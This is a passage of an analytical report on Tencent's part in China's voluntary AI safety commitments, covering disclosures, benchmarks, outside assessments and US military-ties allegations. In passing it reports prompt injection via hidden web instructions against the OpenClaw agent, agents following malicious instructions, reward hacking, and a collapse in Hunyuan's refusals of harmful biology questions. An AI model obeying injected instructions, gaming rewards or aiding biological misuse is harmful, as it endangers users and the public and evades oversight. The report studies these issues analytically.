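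In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed their practices, and CAICT and the AIIA published 43 examples on a new website. Topics included safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the summaries "relatively generic", with little detail on individual companies.

By then five more companies had signed: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026.

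CAICT's report doesn't name the 18 companies. Even if all five newcomers were among them, at least 13 of the original 17 signatories must have disclosed something. Tencent was probably one of them, since CAICT cites it several times as an example of good practice and thanks it for helping with the report. But this is an inference, and at least four signatories disclosed nothing in that round.

What CAICT reports about Tencent covers only part of what it asked for:

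- **Safety team.** Tencent and Alibaba have both "established" organisations for AI safety governance. CAICT gives no size, budget, leader or reporting line for either.
- **Baselines.** CAICT gives no example from Tencent. It cites Alibaba for setting out compliance points on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property, and OpenAI for its risk levels.
- **Red-teaming.** CAICT describes how a professional team should attack a model, but attributes no test or result to Tencent.

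Tencent's own governance report mentions red-teaming and "safety red lines", which may be its baselines under another name, but does not list the red lines. Tencent also says that "robust internal governance" keeps its technical progress anchored in AI safety and security, but the report does not give the details needed to support this claim.

CAICT seems to recognise that disclosure isn't enough. It proposes testing, controlled trials and work with third parties to make sure that companies' disclosures are true and have an effect. Its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests it runs with more than 30 organisations through the AIIA, could serve this purpose. However, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, CAICT has historically published the results without naming the companies, so readers can't tell whether it tested Tencent's models or how they did.

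The benchmark has become more relevant to severe risks. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results that year covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories.

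### Tencent's security tools

CAICT's most specific evidence about Tencent concerns two security tools. The first, AI Infra Guard from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, looks for weaknesses in the software underneath AI systems. It can detect 30 kinds of AI component. It relies on characteristic "fingerprints" to identify the frameworks that developers use to build and train models, and checks those frameworks for vulnerabilities.

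Another of CAICT's examples shows why such checks are useful. Ollama is a popular program for running AI models on one's own computers. When organisations used it to run DeepSeek's models, its default settings left a network port open with no password or other check on who was connecting. Even if the model itself was safe, an attacker could get in remotely and steal sensitive material, feed the system false information or make it unavailable.

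The second tool monitors newly discovered vulnerabilities using an AI software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in an AI system. When a component has a flaw, the inventory makes it much quicker to find every system that contains that component. CAICT lists the tool as a commercial product.

Both tools are relevant to the fourth commitment, on infrastructure. They show that Tencent has expertise in the area, but CAICT doesn't report whether Tencent uses them on its own Hunyuan models, how often, or what it has found. They also don't test how a model behaves. Scanning for unpatched software doesn't show whether a model would deceive its users or help with a weapon, so the tools are little help in judging the second and sixth commitments.

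The report's independence is also questionable. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu helped with the report, which presents Tencent's tools as good practice, and CAICT has an interest in showing that the commitments it drafted are working. This is no reason to doubt that the tools exist, but it makes the report a poor substitute for an audit.

### The Commitments Framework of July 2025

CAICT and several partners released a new version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. It came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

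The first five commitments are essentially the same as in 2024. The sixth now includes preventing the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", but no longer mentions agents, robots or "uncontrollable elements". This makes the new version stronger on misuse by people but weaker on the risk of AI acting without their permission. A new seventh commitment covers public education, skills training and international cooperation, including sharing methods for identifying and reducing risks.

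The text doesn't define a high-risk scenario. At the same session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could be misused in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The drafters may well have meant these dangers, but a signatory could also take the phrase to mean fraud or deepfakes.

It is less clear who has agreed to this version. AI Frontiers called DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. That would be worrying if it meant one of China's leading developers had withdrawn its support. A reply to the article objected that there was no second round to sign. According to the reply, the new document was the AIIA's plan for future work, and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

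The reply is right about the signatures, as far as the published record shows. The published framework names CnAISDA's members as launching it and lists no company signatories. Concordia AI's list of the network's founding members includes no technology companies. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence of how committed it is to safety.

The framework consists of seven commitments, which its preamble calls a code of conduct, so "work plan" is not quite the right description. CAICT also announced it would work with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice, apparently treating companies that signed the 2024 text as participants in the new framework.

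The same uncertainty applies to Tencent. It signed the six commitments of 2024, but there is no public record of it separately accepting the new clauses on misuse and international cooperation. Tencent still has a duty to study uncontrollable elements in agents and robots if only the signed text counts, but not if the framework replaced that text.

### Agents and the rest of 2026

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments under the AIIA's leadership. Concordia AI reported the number of signatories but not their names, so it is unclear whether Tencent signed. Tencent had signed the 2024 commitments, but at least nine of the 22 companies that signed them did not sign the new ones.

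OpenClaw, an agent program, spread rapidly in China, and in March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make it leak data. The AIIA concentrated on cloud providers, collecting their best practices and running security tests. Tencent has a large cloud business, so this work is relevant to it whether or not it signed the agent commitments.

There is no clear sign of a later round of the general commitments. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from May to the end of October 2026 cover a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and a third version of TC260's AI safety governance framework, but none covers a new industry pledge or Tencent specifically. Headlines are weak evidence, since a newsletter could easily report a few new signatures only in the body text.

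According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, highlighted the original voluntary commitments made by 17 Chinese companies.

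## How do outside analysts judge Tencent's role?

Most outside analysts judge Chinese AI companies, including Tencent, as a group. Two assessments concern Tencent specifically: a set of test results for its Hunyuan models, and the US government's allegation that the company has ties to the Chinese military. The others apply to Tencent only to the extent that it resembles its peers.

### Do Chinese and Western companies mean the same thing by safety?

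Singer and Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, disagree about what the AI Safety Commitments mean. Both write about the 17 signatories as a group, and Colville doesn't name Tencent. Singer mentions Tencent only for its technology, quoting Anthropic's Jack Clark, who thought in November 2024 that Hunyuan was possibly the best open-weight model in the world.

Singer sees "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States. The argument rests on the similar wording of the two sets of commitments and on a pattern in Chinese policy. The government often launches a domestic version of an idea, in the Party's own vocabulary, before joining the international version, because ideas with Chinese roots last longer in Chinese politics. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley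 Declaration, the joint statement from the first international AI summit.

On this view, the AI Safety Commitments could be a step towards the Seoul Commitments, and Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul Commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025. Only two of the 16 companies that could have moved from the first set of commitments to the second had done so by then.

Singer also expects regulation to follow the industry alliance's work. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and produced the Joint Pledge, which Singer considers the foundation of China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that is right, Tencent's seat as a vice-chair of the alliance mattered more than the pledge's voluntary status suggests, since it gave the company early notice of future law. But Singer doesn't trace any particular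 rule to the pledge, and regulators may have been responding to the same public worries as the industry.

Colville thinks the shared word "safety" hides different aims. TC260 had been working publicly on its generative AI standards for ten months when the companies signed, and ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to them. The signatories therefore knew the state's definition of AI safety, which put the regime's political security first.

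A key body in the drafting process helped write sample test questions that show how broad this definition is. They class advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism. Colville adds that some Western researchers count an authoritarian government's control of public opinion among the catastrophic risks of AI. A model could therefore pass a Chinese safety test because of behaviour that these researchers consider dangerous.

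The argument fits Tencent less well than it fits Baidu or Alibaba, which helped draft the standards. The standards are a good guide to what Hunyuan will refuse to discuss, but they show little about what Tencent wanted from the commitments.

To show the effect, Colville asked models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models recommended none and instead described the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

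A single question makes a good illustration but a poor measurement. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a larger test, which Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises. CAISI asked each model 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and scored how far the answers repeated Communist Party talking points:

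| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (in Chinese) | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, released four months later (in Chinese) | 25.7% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | About 25% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B | About 14% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.4% to 3.6% |

CAISI didn't use the companies' own apps, so the political slant must come from the models themselves, not from a filter in the apps. This supports Colville's claim about Chinese models in general much more strongly. Neither Colville nor CAISI tested Hunyuan.

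### What evidence would decide between them?

Singer mostly describes what companies promised, while Colville describes what the state requires of them, so their arguments conflict less than they seem to. A company could censor its chatbot and also worry about bioweapons. Colville notes that two scientists who contributed to the standards had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer, and takes their involvement as a sign that the standards reflect how China understands safety. Their work on both also suggests that some experts take both kinds of risk seriously.

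Singer's account better explains why the commitments exist. The regulator already controls political content through the filing system, so a voluntary pledge would add very little if censorship were the only goal. Singer's account also explains why CAICT pointed the signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk policies as references.

Colville's account better explains the text's omissions, such as the lack of any mention of severe threats or of a point at which a company must stop. But these omissions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company with no political motive might also prefer a promise that commits it to little.

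A more informative test would be how companies handle dangers unrelated to politics. If Singer is right, they should look for dangerous capabilities, publish what they find, and sometimes delay or restrict a release, even when no regulator has asked them to. If Colville is right, their models should get steadily better at following the Party line while safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks continue to get little attention.

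Remler reports that no technical paper for a Chinese model mentions testing for biological risks, although Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards against them. This is some evidence for the second outcome, but it covers only published papers and doesn't rule out private tests at Tencent or elsewhere.

More recent news supports Singer's view. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported on curbs on offensive cyber uses of Kimi and on DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. None of these examples involves Tencent. They are also harder to interpret than a year earlier, because China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological misuse, as Concordia AI reported in September. A company that acts on these risks now may be doing so out of conviction or because it expects new rules.

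### Hunyuan's answers to dangerous biology questions

The most direct evidence about Tencent's models comes from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from leading developers worldwide for risks related to cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It applies the same tests to every developer's models, unlike a company's own report.

One of the biology tests measures how often models refuse to answer questions about harmful uses of biology. Remler reports, based on the platform's data, that the refusal rate of Tencent's Hunyuan models fell from 98 percent to 6 percent over successive releases.

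This is a terrible result, and the drop is too large to put down to chance. ByteDance's Doubao models also fell, from 96 to 7 percent, and MiniMax's fell from 34 percent to less than 1. In the platform's first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, 35 percent of all models refused fewer than half of the questions. Still, the report singled out Hunyuan for a steep rise in biological risk.

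Remler attributes the collapse to the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In Remler's view, developers had added safety measures to each generation of models separately, so the measures didn't carry over when the design changed. This explanation is plausible, especially since the same thing happened at three companies, but only the companies could confirm it.

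A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer, not how much its answers would help. A model that knows little about pathogens can answer every question and still be nearly useless to someone planning an attack. The 6 percent figure therefore shows that a safeguard was missing, but not how dangerous the model was without it.

It also doesn't prove that Tencent broke its December 2024 promise to test models before release, because Remler doesn't date the two Hunyuan releases. If the later one came out after Tencent signed, Tencent's tests may not have covered biology, or Tencent may have found the problem and released the model anyway.

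It is unclear whether Tencent has fixed the problem. Remler writes that refusal rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the collapse, and names Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking among the models that now refuse most harmful biology questions, but gives no later figure for Hunyuan. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. In August, an update to the platform showed risk indices rising severalfold. These trends cover many developers, and Hunyuan may not have followed them.

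CAICT's test results, mostly published without company names and "cursory" in Remler's view, don't fill this gap.

### What the CNAS study adds about Tencent

Remler counts Tencent among the seven Chinese developers whose systems most threaten US national security. (The summary lists Baidu where the main text lists ByteDance, but Tencent is in both.) Apart from the biology result, the study contains little about Tencent's safety. Remler also notes that Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot passed 50 million daily users during the 2026 Lunar New Year holiday, and that Tencent is developing "world models", which simulate physical environments and can help train robots.

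Tencent's safeguards matter partly because of the number of users, but the biology figures are for Hunyuan models, not the Yuanbao app.

Many of Remler's most alarming numbers come from tests of DeepSeek, so they may not apply to Tencent. CAISI found, for instance, that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on US models to follow malicious instructions.

The study's general conclusions are also stronger than some of its evidence supports. Remler writes that Chinese developers "have done nothing to address" biological risks, shortly after naming Chinese models with high refusal rates. Remler's claim that China's AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" is hard to reconcile with the observation that Chinese regulations call for biological safeguards. Poor enforcement of these rules would be a serious but separate criticism.

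### Why the Future of Life Institute didn't grade Tencent

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. One of the experts was Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles.

Three of the nine companies are Chinese. Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses internationally, and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek an F. The best grade went to Anthropic:

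| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |

Tencent isn't in the index, but its absence isn't evidence of how safe it is. The institute chose companies by their position on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026, and by whether they were still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had dropped out of the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research.

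None of these criteria concerns safety, so a company could miss selection however good or bad its safety practices are. The institute also left out ByteDance and Moonshot. It doesn't explain individual omissions, but it had already included DeepSeek and two other Asian companies, so it didn't need Tencent for regional balance.

Some of the criticism of the Chinese companies would probably also apply to Tencent. The reviewers faulted all three for having no full published safety framework and no clear whistleblowing policy. They also criticised the companies for deferring to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. Tencent hasn't published a full framework either, and it would get no credit on the indicator for the Seoul Commitments. But its annual governance report describes internal reviews and a channel for reporting misconduct, which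 might count in its favour. Its overall grade is hard to predict, particularly because the reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator.

The index relies mainly on public documents and a company survey, so it may underrate companies that tell their regulator more than they tell the public. To reduce this problem, the institute explained Chinese regulation to the reviewers. Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't.

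In the index, the Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. If Western companies continue in this direction, their position will become more like Tencent's, which is not the convergence Singer hoped for.

### The US allegation of military ties

The US Defense Department added Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2025, and Tencent's Hong Kong shares fell 7.3 percent in a day. Tencent immediately denied being a Chinese military company, in a statement quoted in Palumbo's *Tencent Fights Against Its Designation as a Chinese Military Company*. According to ABC News' *Chinese tech companies Tencent, CATL and others protest US listings*, Tencent called the listing a "mistake" and said it would ask the department to reconsider and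 was prepared to take legal action if necessary.

Tencent was still on the US list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives only one sentence of explanation, which says that Tencent "is indirectly affiliated with the PLA" (the People's Liberation Army). It cites no contract, product or shareholding, so outsiders can't judge from the notice how close the alleged connection is or whether it involves AI.

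The same list includes Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime, three of the companies most comparable to Tencent, but on different grounds. According to the notice, all three are indirectly affiliated with SASAC, the body that supervises state-owned companies. The notice also classes them as "military-civil fusion" contributors, meaning civilian companies that support China's defence industry, because they are affiliated with MIIT.

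MIIT also guides the AIIA, to which Tencent belongs. But the notice doesn't explain what the MIIT affiliation consists of or apply that label to Tencent, so the allegation against Tencent doesn't seem to be based on its membership of the alliance.

Fortune (2026) reported that the United States had declared Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to be "aiding" China's armed forces. For Tencent, "aiding" is stronger than the published wording, which describes an indirect affiliation that could take many forms.

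Remler's study is also inconclusive. It argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Party's requests, which would mean Tencent could be made to comply. On what companies have actually done, it cites an analysis of Chinese military purchasing records that found growing use of advanced AI systems, particularly those of Alibaba and DeepSeek, but it doesn't mention any military purchase of Tencent's models.

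Tencent's AI principles are of little help in answering the allegation, because neither ARCC nor the 2026 text rules out military work. If Tencent had published a ban on military work, as Megvii did on weaponising its technology, it could point to a rule that outsiders might check its conduct against.

The main legal consequence of being listed is that the Defense Department is barred from dealing with the company from June 2026. To get off the list, a company must submit a detailed explanation with supporting evidence. Fortune reported that Tencent had been seeking removal. The department must revise the list at least once a year until the end of 2030.
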